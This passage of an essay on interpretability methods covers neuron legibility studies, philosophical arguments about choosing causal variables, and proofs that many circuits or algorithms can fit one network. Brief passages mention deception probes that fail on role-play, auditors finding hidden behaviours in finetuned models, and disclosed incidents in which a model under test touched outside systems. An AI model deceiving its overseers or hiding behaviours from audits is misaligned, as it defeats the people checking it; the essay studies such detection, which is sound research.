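Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata changed the network's architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts as superposition would predict. The neuron that responded to cats and cars turned out to respond to a V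 shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

The other part concerns language models, where Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations, or poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main function, another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In an automated study from 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the study's most generous measure. Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures of functions as growth from a single starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence.

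Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor could count these as one job or several. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough indication and is more interested in why different things share a neuron.

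Other researchers were less impressed. In the reactions that *Media Monitor* summarises, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Nanda also objected that it stretches the meaning of "readable", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's may be compatible, because someone can name most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together.

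Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect replacement of this kind would have repaired. The result is evidence of more than legibility, because the description had to be good enough to predict values that could partly replace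 the neuron's own.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping directions in the running total, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If so, an investigator could read the neurons directly and would need an autoencoder's learned list only for the running total.

### Whether a legible unit is a main cause

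If most neurons have one main function, researchers can use the neurons themselves as candidate causes, without any further training. But a model uses so many neurons at once that it is doubtful whether a few of them account for most of a change in the output.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep for every piece of text if its error was to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear description, 286,000 is far too many for a list of main causes. The test does require the model to preserve all of its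 predictions, however, and a single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons.

Recall of simple facts tests this view more directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the mechanism was understandable but had no dominant part. An investigator could treat the whole group as one variable, but would then have to decide which neurons belong to it, so a person would again be choosing the candidate variables.

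The inputs that activate a unit can also be a poor guide to what it does, as with the two features for green. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" to the output both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The existing automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John, so a reader who relied on it would miss this contribution, which is obvious from the neuron's output.

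Other variables might matter a great deal but be hard to read in either way. A unit that counted the steps of some internal procedure, for example, would make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure. A network might also follow a rule that no unit represents. A chess program can move its knights correctly because many of its circuits interact, even if no part of it represents the rule for how knights move. A search restricted to legible units would miss both the hard-to-read variables and the unrepresented rules.

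The lists are still useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen by their activating texts and their outputs steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The lists provide good hypotheses, but researchers then have to use interventions to establish which are true for the behaviour in question.

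### Exceptions that a short explanation leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any list of units can lead to useful short explanations. They think a paragraph is unlikely to capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes. If it could, a much simpler model might have done the same job. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it drops the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases. They cite a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

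The objection is strong against a summary of a whole model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, because most of what a model stores is irrelevant to that behaviour. A description of how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence can leave out everything the model has learned about chemistry. The objection is weaker still against an explanation of a single output. Suppressing feature B changed the answer about grass, and this remains true however the model behaves on other prompts.

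The difficulty returns when people use an explanation to predict what a model will do in new situations. They can state the range of inputs they tested it on and report how much it leaves unexplained, as with the error terms in attribution graphs. But an average is not enough, because a 2.9% rise in a model's average error could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from complete failure on a few rare texts. Hendrycks and Hiscott are concerned about the second possibility. To rule it out, researchers have to search for the inputs on which the explanation does worst.

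Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to amplify or suppress traits such as honesty. This approach can also miss exceptions. The deception probes described in the previous section look for such patterns, and they were almost perfect on scenarios similar to their training data but much worse on role-playing.

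## The philosophical case that no general procedure exists

Every method described so far requires a person to choose something, such as the baseline for an attribution, the contrasting prompt for a patch, or the neurons that count as one group. Philosophers of science argued about similar choices long before interpretability research began, because biologists, doctors and historians also have to pick a few causes out of many. Several philosophers concluded that no fixed rules can determine these choices. Their arguments concern four tasks: finding the variables, selecting one cause from many conditions, dividing credit between causes that interact, and thinking of a new hypothesis.

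### Where the variables come from

Causal methods start from a set of variables, and different sets can lead to different conclusions about what causes what. If the methods don't determine which set to use, none of them is a complete procedure for finding main causes, because someone has to choose the variables first.

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) illustrates a bad choice of causal variable with an imaginary clinical trial. Patients use diet to keep their total cholesterol at either a high or a medium level, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. But total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can consist of much LDL and little HDL, or of moderate amounts of both, and these mixtures carry different risks. The trial therefore doesn't measure "the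 effect of total cholesterol", and better randomisation would not help. An Alignment Forum post, *but where do the variables of my causal model come from*, uses the same example to show how studies could reach opposite results, and how they would agree once LDL and HDL became separate variables.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose the output is x₁ − x₂, and an investigator wants to know the effect of the sum x₁ + x₂. Setting the sum to 1 could mean setting the inputs to (1, 0), which gives an output of 1, or to (0, 1), which gives −1, so the sum has no definite effect. In the two-input network from the opening section, however, every pair of inputs that adds up to 1 gives an output of 1, so setting the sum to 1 does have a definite effect.

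Dong calls an intervention well defined in a particular study if the effect has a definite size under ideal interventions and the investigator can work out that size from the interventions available. A variable that fails this test for one effect can pass it for another, so total cholesterol may still be useful for studying other health outcomes. Whether a variable passes also depends on the study's aims, data and resources, so Dong doubts that anyone will find a convenient recipe for choosing causal variables.

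This argument gives a reason to doubt that a general procedure exists, but it doesn't prove that none does, and computers can already do part of the work. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) proposes a way to detect ill-defined variables from data. The check is even easier in a neural network, because a program can set the sum to 1 in a thousand different ways and test whether the outputs agree. But this kind of test only rejects bad variables, so a person or a program still has to propose better ones.

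### Criteria that pick the wrong variable

The philosopher James Woodward, whose interventionist account of causation underlies much of this work, has proposed criteria for choosing between variables. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, tests whether these criteria are sufficient to select the explanations that scientists give. Her main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. Most people would say that it pecked because the target was red, and that "because it was scarlet" is too specific.

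Woodward's main criterion, proportionality, is supposed to favour "red" over "scarlet" as the cause of a pigeon's pecking when the pigeon pecks at anything red. It requires each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. "Red or not red" passes, since the pigeon pecks at red things and not at others. But "scarlet or cyan" passes too, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. Proportionality alone therefore can't rule out the scarlet explanation, which seems too specific.

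Franklin-Hall then adds a requirement, suggested by Woodward's remarks, that the variable should cover every way the effect might come about. This favours red over scarlet, but it also favours an even broader variable over red. If food, a tickle under the chin or an electric current in the cerebellum would also make the pigeon peck, the best variable is now "red target, food, tickle or current, as opposed to none of these", which no scientist would use to explain a peck.

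Adding a third criterion, stability, doesn't solve the problem. A causal relationship is stable if it holds under many background conditions. The long list is less stable than red because it depends on more conditions, such as light for seeing a red target and perhaps moving air for smelling food. But one can write these conditions into the variable, as in "a red target and enough light, or food and enough moving air", and so on. The resulting variable satisfies all three criteria perfectly, yet it conveys only that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks.

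The counterpart for a language model's refusals is the variable "whether the prompt is one that this model refuses". It matches refusals one to one, covers every prompt and holds in all conditions, so a program that ranked candidate causes by these three criteria would put it first. A safety researcher would learn nothing from it. A preference for short descriptions might exclude it, but only if someone had already chosen which terms the descriptions could use, since "the prompts this model refuses" is already very short.

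Franklin-Hall considers two further restrictions and is satisfied with neither. The first would allow only natural variables, but philosophers would probably end up choosing whichever variables scientists already use. The second would allow only variables that people can manipulate, which would make the right explanation depend on the tools of the time. In a neural network, the second restriction would exclude very little, because researchers can overwrite any activation. The first is more promising for neural networks than for Franklin-Hall's examples. Sparse autoencoders and the audits of single neurons are attempts to find a network's natural variables, and researchers can intervene to test whether the network uses what they find.

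Franklin-Hall's objection shows that these three criteria do not determine the variables, but it leaves open whether a longer list could. Woodward described proportionality as providing "some guidance" on the choice of variables, and guidance can be good without being an algorithm. For example, a doctor who knows why total cholesterol is a poor variable will look for its components, even though no formula produced the idea of LDL. The criteria give more guidance in some fields than in others. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that they are hard to apply to social scientists' concepts.

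The argument from variables is therefore a serious objection to a fully automatic procedure, unless a network's structure determines what its variables are. It doesn't rule out a procedure in which a person makes some of the choices, because the person can choose the variables. Woodward's criteria are good rules of thumb for choosing them.

### Truthfulness as a variable

Reber (2026), in *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, applies the argument to language models and draws a stronger conclusion. Reber holds that defining the variables is a subjective step that comes before any causal inference, and that formal methods cannot perform or check this step. They can at most falsify some hypotheses about the variables someone has chosen.

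Reber borrows an example from epidemiology, where the question of whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how and over what period a person's weight would change. The claim that an attention head makes a model truthful is indefinite in the same way, because it doesn't specify the intervention or what counts as truthful. A more precise intervention determines exactly which numbers in the model change, but it doesn't establish what those numbers mean. Reber says some of his own work missed this, including a paper that proposed a more precise replacement for activation patching.

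One reader asked whether unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without human labels, could avoid the problem. Reber answered that it moves the subjective choices to how the data is represented and which constraints the discovered variables must satisfy. People judge those constraints by whether the results look right on familiar examples. For example, sparse autoencoders use a sparsity penalty, which can favour a "red circle" feature even when the network represents "red" and "circle" separately.

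Reber's remedy comes from the statistician David Freedman, who admired how John Snow investigated cholera in London in 1854. Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied each household with water, the kind of work Freedman called "shoe leather". For language models, Reber recommends defining each variable in ordinary words, having a language model judge whether a text fits the definition, and having people check a sample of its judgements. Reber also recommends publishing the definition and the labelling procedure along with the code. "Helpful" and "helpful without increasing the company's liability" are different variables, and readers can dispute the choice only if they can see which one the researchers used.

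Reber and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a method called RATE, which measures how much a quality such as helpfulness affects the score that a reward model gives a text. They had a language model rewrite each text to change only that quality, but the rewriting introduced other differences. So they had the model rewrite the result, and used the two rewrites to correct for the unintended changes.

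The choice of question is subjective, but whether a variable, once defined, predicts the effects of interventions is a matter of fact. In Goodfire's study of neurons, activations that a model predicted from written descriptions could partly replace the real ones, whether or not anyone found the descriptions plausible. The model did learn the meanings of its words from people, as Reber could reply, but anyone can run it again without making a fresh judgement. Reber's own remedy also follows fixed rules once someone has written the definition and people have checked the labels, so it is close to a general procedure in which people supply some of the choices.

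### Selecting one cause from many conditions

Even when researchers agree on a set of variables, they still have to decide which causes to report. A forest fire may depend on a dropped cigarette, dry wood and oxygen. There would have been no fire if any one of them had been missing, yet people say that the cigarette caused it. John Stuart Mill thought that such selections were capricious and had no scientific basis. David Lewis similarly called them "invidious distinctions" between equal causes. If they are right, no procedure can discover the main cause by examining the system, because all the causes in it are equal.

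The usual reply is that a comparison settles which cause to select. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) reviews several versions of this reply, including Germund Hesslow's suggestion that people select a cause relative to an object of comparison. The philosopher Kenneth Waters uses the example of a red-eyed fruit fly whose eye colour depends on both a gene and the temperature at which it grew up. The gene explains this fly's red eyes when a biologist compares it with flies that grew up at the same temperature but have a different version of the gene, and the temperature explains them when the comparison is with flies that have the same version but grew up at a different temperature.

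Stating the comparison would also settle many questions about AI systems and help investigators avoid pointless disputes about which cause is the real one. The test environment explains why the incidents that Anthropic disclosed differ from a correctly isolated test of the same model, while the model's dispositions explain why they differ from a test of another model that has internet access but leaves outside systems alone.

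Franklin-Hall finds this reply incomplete. People usually say that a brick broke a window, not that the absence of a wall did, without having any population or comparison in mind. They also select causes in regular ways, which suggests that their selections follow some principle. A theory that explains every selection by an unspoken comparison, without explaining where the comparison comes from, can fit almost any selection.

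Franklin-Hall's own principle is that a good explanation says little and makes the event much more secure. To measure the second part, she imagines many situations that differ slightly from the actual one and counts how many contain the event. This is its baseline stability. She then adds the proposed cause to every situation where it is missing and counts again:

stability boost = stability with the cause added − baseline stability

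The best explanation gives the largest stability boost per unit of information it contains. Suppose, for example, that a fire needs both oxygen and a spark, that these occur independently, and that mentioning each adds the same amount of information to an explanation.

| Share of situations with oxygen, with a spark | Boost from oxygen | Boost from the spark | Boost from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% (a forest) | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
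| 1%, 99% (a factory that keeps oxygen out) | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 10%, 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

In the forest, the fire occurs in about 1% of the situations (0.99 × 0.01). Adding a spark to all of them raises this to 99%, while adding oxygen barely raises it. For the same reason, oxygen is the best explanation in the factory. Franklin-Hall argues that the principle also explains why biologists attribute a turtle's sex to the temperature of the egg and a mammal's to its chromosomes, although sex in both animals depends on genes and environment.

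In the last row, neither condition does much alone, but together they do enough to justify citing both. Franklin-Hall acknowledges a case of this kind, a car crash that results from an angry driver, high speed and a wet road. Her principle requires the explanation to include all three causes, but a police officer may blame the speed and a psychologist the anger. She concedes that practical interests determine which part of the explanation each person gives.

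If Franklin-Hall's principle is right, Mill and Lewis were too quick to call selection arbitrary. The calculation in the table follows fixed rules, and a computer could apply them to a network. But the calculation needs a list of candidate causes, a measure of cost and a set of nearby situations. Franklin-Hall takes no position on whether that set is objective, and she needs a further restriction to stop contrived lists of alternatives from coming out best. For a language model, someone would have to decide which prompts count as nearby and how often each occurs. The argument from selection therefore rules out a procedure that receives only a network and a behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that selection must remain a matter of taste once someone has specified the other inputs.

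### Dividing credit between causes that interact

Asking for each cause's share instead of a single main cause doesn't always help. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that when genes and environment interact, there may be no fact about how much each contributed to a trait. If two people both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each person's bricks, but we can't do this if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. The philosopher Elliott Sober later developed the argument, and distinguished each cause's contribution to a single outcome from its role in explaining differences within a population.

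The simplest example is a network that multiplies its two inputs:

y = x₁ · x₂

If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6. Without either input it would be 0, and no further fact about the multiplication assigns part of the 6 to x₁ and the rest to x₂. (The Shapley value would give each input 3, but that follows from its rule for dividing credit.) It is still possible to ask which input accounts for more of the variation in the output. Suppose the inputs are independent, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². Writing each input as its mean plus a deviation, x₁ = μ₁ + d₁ and x₂ = μ₂ + d₂, gives

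y = μ₁μ₂ + μ₂d₁ + μ₁d₂ + d₁d₂

The first term is constant. The other three are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of y = μ₂²σ₁² + μ₁²σ₂² + σ₁²σ₂²

The first part comes from x₁ alone, the second from x₂ alone, and the third from the two together. The table gives each part's share for different ranges of inputs.

| Means of x₁ and x₂ | Variances of x₁ and x₂ | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Interaction |
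|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 0.01 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1, 1 | 0.01, 1 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The network is the same in every row, but the dominant cause is x₁ in the first row and x₂ in the second. When both means are 0, neither input alone accounts for any variation, although each has a large effect when the other is far from 0. Studying the weights alone can't show which input dominates, because that depends on the inputs the network receives. Products of this kind are common in language models, where an attention head multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the text.

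The measure of the output matters as well. If both inputs are always positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log y = log x₁ + log x₂

The interaction disappears when an investigator measures percentage changes in the network's output instead of absolute changes, which makes it possible to divide the credit cleanly. Interaction therefore depends partly on how someone chose to measure the output.

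Causal questions about products still have answers under Lewontin's argument. When x₂ is 3, raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by exactly 3, whatever other inputs the network might have received. The argument refutes the idea that each input has its own share that holds for every range of inputs. A procedure given the range and the measure can still calculate all the numbers in the table, including those for the last row. The main cause in that row is the pair, so a procedure can identify it correctly only if it is allowed to return combinations of inputs.

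### Discovery without rules

So far the candidates have been available to choose from, but often the difficult part is thinking of the right one. Hempel's *Scientific Inquiry* illustrates this with the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. In 1844, 8.2% of mothers in the hospital's First Maternity Division died of childbed fever, compared with 2.3% in the Second.

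Semmelweis ruled out overcrowding because the Second Division was more crowded, and he found no difference between the divisions in diet or general care. Some people thought the priest who walked through the First Division on his way to dying patients frightened the women into illness. Semmelweis had the priest take another route, without his bell, and the deaths continued. Having the women give birth on their sides, as in the Second Division, made no difference either. A commission blamed rough examinations by medical students, but after the hospital halved the number of students, deaths fell briefly and then rose higher than ever.

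The decisive clue came by accident, when a student's scalpel cut one of Semmelweis's colleagues during an autopsy and the colleague died with the same symptoms as the mothers. Semmelweis realised that doctors and students were carrying material from corpses to the maternity ward on their hands. He ordered the students to wash their hands in chlorinated lime before each examination, and in 1848 the First Division's death rate was down to 1.27%, slightly below the Second's.

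Someone testing only the variables already under discussion could have rejected them all without reaching this answer. The closest was the number of examinations by students, but reducing it still left doctors with contaminated hands examining patients. The new variable was whether an examiner's hands carried matter from a corpse, and even that was too narrow. Semmelweis and his colleagues later examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only routine washing, twelve other women, eleven of whom died. He concluded that decaying matter from living bodies could also cause the disease.

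Hempel argues that scientists cannot first record all the facts and then derive a theory from them, because there are infinitely many facts. They need a hypothesis to decide which ones to collect. The lecture notes *Recent Problems of Induction* summarise his conclusion that no mechanical procedure leads from observations to suitable hypotheses.

Part of Hempel's argument is weaker for neural networks. A network has a finite list of weights, and a computer can record every activation in a run, so an investigator is in a far better position than Semmelweis was. It is still hard to see which combinations of those numbers form useful variables. Hempel's argument also concerns a mechanical rule that leads reliably from data to the right hypothesis. A program, like a person, can generate plausible hypotheses and test them without that guarantee. The argument therefore counts against a fully automatic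 procedure guaranteed to find the right answer, but much less against one that often finds a good answer and checks it.

Norton's *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002) points out that generalising from known instances to all instances comes with no measure of how strongly the instances support the conclusion. Norton's solution, the material theory of induction, is that this support comes from facts about the subject, not from a universal rule. For example, one run of a neural network can show how every exact copy will respond to the same prompt at the same settings, because the copies perform the same calculation. A thousand runs of that network may reveal little about one trained differently. The number of observations matters less than what the investigator knows about how the systems are related, and a procedure that ignored this knowledge would often be far too confident or far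 too cautious.

### Testing a theory of causation by examples

A defender of a general procedure might answer all this by building and testing one. Philosophers have tried something similar with definitions of causation, proposing a definition, looking for a story in which it gives the wrong result, and revising it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, forty years of intense discussion have cast doubt on every simple definition based on what would have happened otherwise.

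Glymour and colleagues, in *Actual causation* (2010), argue that testing definitions against example cases will not lead philosophers to a correct theory, though they do not claim that such a theory is impossible. Philosophers test only a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and cases with more causes produce new puzzles. If an effect either happens or not, and depends on two causes that are each present or absent, there are 16 possible patterns of dependence. With five causes there are more than 4 billion. They also doubt that philosophers' verdicts on such cases have any special authority, and note that psychologists know little about whether other people share them.

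Benchmarks for interpretability methods have the same weakness to some extent. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers very few of a model's behaviours, but its designers could check results against measured effects and one circuit they had built themselves, which are better standards than intuition. The criticism by Glymour and colleagues is a good reason to distrust a procedure that has passed a few tests, but it is not evidence that every procedure would fail.

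### A true causal model as the standard

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that explanations do have a correct answer to aim at, namely the true causal model of the system. He thinks researchers disagree because they have hardly tried to find it. A causal model lists the variables, gives an equation for how each depends on the others, and specifies the probabilities of the outside influences. Reber objects that networks have no random outside influences, so they may not count as standard causal models. Karimi's solution is to treat the particular input as the outside influence.

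Karimi sorts questions about AI systems into six types. Two are about the data, two are about how the system works, and two are about its individual decisions, including what would have changed them. He proves that someone who knows the true causal model can answer all six, provided that the causal model has no loops and leaves out no common causes. He also proves that anyone with a different causal model will get at least one of them wrong.

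Both results follow closely from their assumptions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true model, so the first theorem is almost true by definition. For the second, he assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two models under consideration. He argues that such a standard is useful even if nobody can reach it, and compares it to the best possible classifier, which statisticians use as a limit although they rarely know what it is.

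Neural networks are an unusual test of this proposal, because researchers already have a true causal model of any network whose weights they know. Karimi therefore describes mechanistic interpretability as a successful case of exact causal discovery. But people cannot follow billions of variables, so he thinks researchers also need to group them into larger ones people can understand. Even when the true model is as simple as y = x₁ · x₂, researchers cannot tell which input dominates until they specify the range of inputs.

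The standard is more useful for judging answers than for finding them. If one investigator claims that x₁ accounts for 98% of the variation over a stated range, and another claims that x₂ does, the true model shows which of them is right. Some explanations of a network are therefore better than others. The standard also supports a procedure in which people supply the choices, since anyone can check the results once those choices are explicit. A fully automatic procedure would also need the true model to determine how to group its variables, but Karimi accepts that no single correct grouping exists. He recommends choosing a grouping with the people who will use the explanation.

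## The mathematical case: many explanations can fit one network

Karimi's standard can show that one explanation is better than another, but it doesn't guarantee a single best explanation. Even when a researcher has chosen the variables and has a precise hypothesis about how the network uses them, that hypothesis and a rival that contradicts it may both pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence is compatible with only one value of it. A series of mathematical results suggests that the answers to many questions about networks are not identifiable, and that other questions take too long to answer in the worst case.

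### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers often state a hypothesis as a short algorithm. Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their total. It might compute S = a + b and then add c, or compute T = b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the right total for every input, so researchers can't tell from the outputs alone which one the network follows.

An interchange intervention can. Suppose the network has two hidden units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and its output is h₁ + h₂. To test the first algorithm:

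1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, say (5, 5, 4), and record h₁, which is 10.
3. Run the base input again with h₁ set to 10. The output is 10 + 3 = 13.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm by setting S to 10. Its output is also 13.

In the second algorithm, the swap sets T to 9 and gives 1 + 9 = 10. No swap of the network's units produces 10, so the second algorithm fails. Swapping the network's units is ordinary activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact result. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. If matching interventions always have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

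The variables of an algorithm rarely line up with single units. Consider a second network with h₁ = a + b + c, h₂ = a + b − c, and an output equal to h₁. On the same two inputs, swapping h₁ gives 14 and swapping h₂ leaves 6, so neither unit holds a + b. But half the sum of the two units is a + b, which means that the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 holds it. The researcher can swap only the part of the activations that lies along v:

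h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

With h_base = (6, 0) and h_source = (14, 6), this gives h′ = (13, 7) and an output of 13, as the first algorithm requires.

The usual way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A person chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. DAS starts with some rotation of the layer's activations, performs many interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates, and measures the probability the network gives to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to raise that probability, while the network's weights stay fixed.

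The search needs varied pairs. For the pair above, the direction (7, −1), scaled to length 1, also gives exactly 13. With (5, 5, 9) as the source, the output should still be 13, but this direction gives 18.6. Testing more pairs therefore rules out some wrong directions, but it is still debatable whether the second network uses a + b at all, because its output depends only on h₁, which already holds the finished total.

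### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Even a small system can have many competing explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The operation XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One part computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, and one always gives 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which simplifies to x₂.

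Of the 64 possible subsets of these parts, 16 reproduce the output for every input. Five of those are minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller working circuit. One is the part that computes x₂ directly. The other four each combine a copy of x₁ with a copy of x₁ ⊕ x₂ to calculate x₂. A search that stopped at the first minimal circuit it found could return any of the five.

In 2025 Maxime Méloux, Silviu Maniu and colleagues searched toy neural networks exhaustively in this way. They found many incompatible circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and many remained even when they required the circuits to be minimal. Several algorithms could match one network perfectly under interchange interventions, and one algorithm could match several subspaces of the network. Nobody can repeat such a search on a large language model, so these results show that the problem exists but not how bad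 it is in the models people use.

Better experiments sometimes remove the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system in which two internal parts, A and B, both copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. When a proposed circuit is tested by zeroing everything outside it, A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats them alike can break the tie, because swapping them changes nothing.

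If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1, but the explanation that contains only B gives 0. Likewise, setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that contains only A. The explanation that contains both is the only candidate that passes every test, so preferring small circuits would have excluded the right answer. Adding such tests can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. The tests to add are obvious in this system, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, where backups may become active only in some contexts.

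### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS normally uses rotations, which are linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues therefore asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as the swapped values are ones that inputs can produce. The theorem has four further assumptions:

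- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
- Two different inputs never give a layer the same activations.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activations of that layer would produce the answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can recover the whole input from the activations, and the third means it can produce new activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm gives. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore act as a lookup table and compute the algorithm's answer itself. This argument doesn't apply to the first adding network, which breaks the second assumption. Its hidden units are (3, 3) for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so no map can recover b + c from them. Language models probably satisfy the second assumption quite well. Sutter and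 colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost always give different inputs different activations.

Proving that a map exists does little to show whether training will find it, so the researchers tested flexible maps built from small reversible networks. In one task, a three-layer network received two pairs of short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the accuracy of the natural algorithm, which first checks whether each pair matches, dropped sharply in the third layer. With the flexible maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer indicated which layers held the algorithm's variables. The flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

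The experiments on language models used the indirect-object sentences and an algorithm whose single intermediate variable records the order of the two names. Of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, only the two largest had learned the task. Flexible maps still matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect when the weights were random, and somewhat worse for the two small models after training. A model that can't choose the right name doesn't contain a working procedure for choosing it, so the map must have supplied the procedure.

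This resembles the problem with large probes, which could memorise random tags, and a similar control helps here. When the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data, the match broke down. The theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, and requiring it to do so may rule out many of the worst maps. Some matches also failed in practice. For the list task, an algorithm that copied the first list and did the rest in one step stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were still too small.

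### The dispute over subspaces

Linear maps can mislead too, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued. Consider a network that passes its input x directly to the output and also has two hidden units. The first copies x, but no later part reads it. The second is always 0, although the output would rise if it ever became active:

output = x + 2h₂, where h₁ = x and h₂ = 0

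Take x = 0 as the base and x = 2 as the source. Replacing both units has no effect, because h₂ is 0 in both runs. But swapping only the component along (1, 1)/√2 moves the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output rises to 2, exactly as it would if x reached the output through these units. The swap combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but does not affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but never varies.

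Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect-object task. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to hold the positions of the names, although that layer contributes very little to the circuit. They also showed that swapping a fact along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between where a fact appeared to be stored and where edits worked.

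They did not reject the method. DAS found a direction for the same positions in the running total that all layers share, and further experiments supported it. They also considered a more charitable interpretation of the bad cases, in which the layer does carry the information, along two directions whose effects cancel. They thought this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would then have to contain such a pair.

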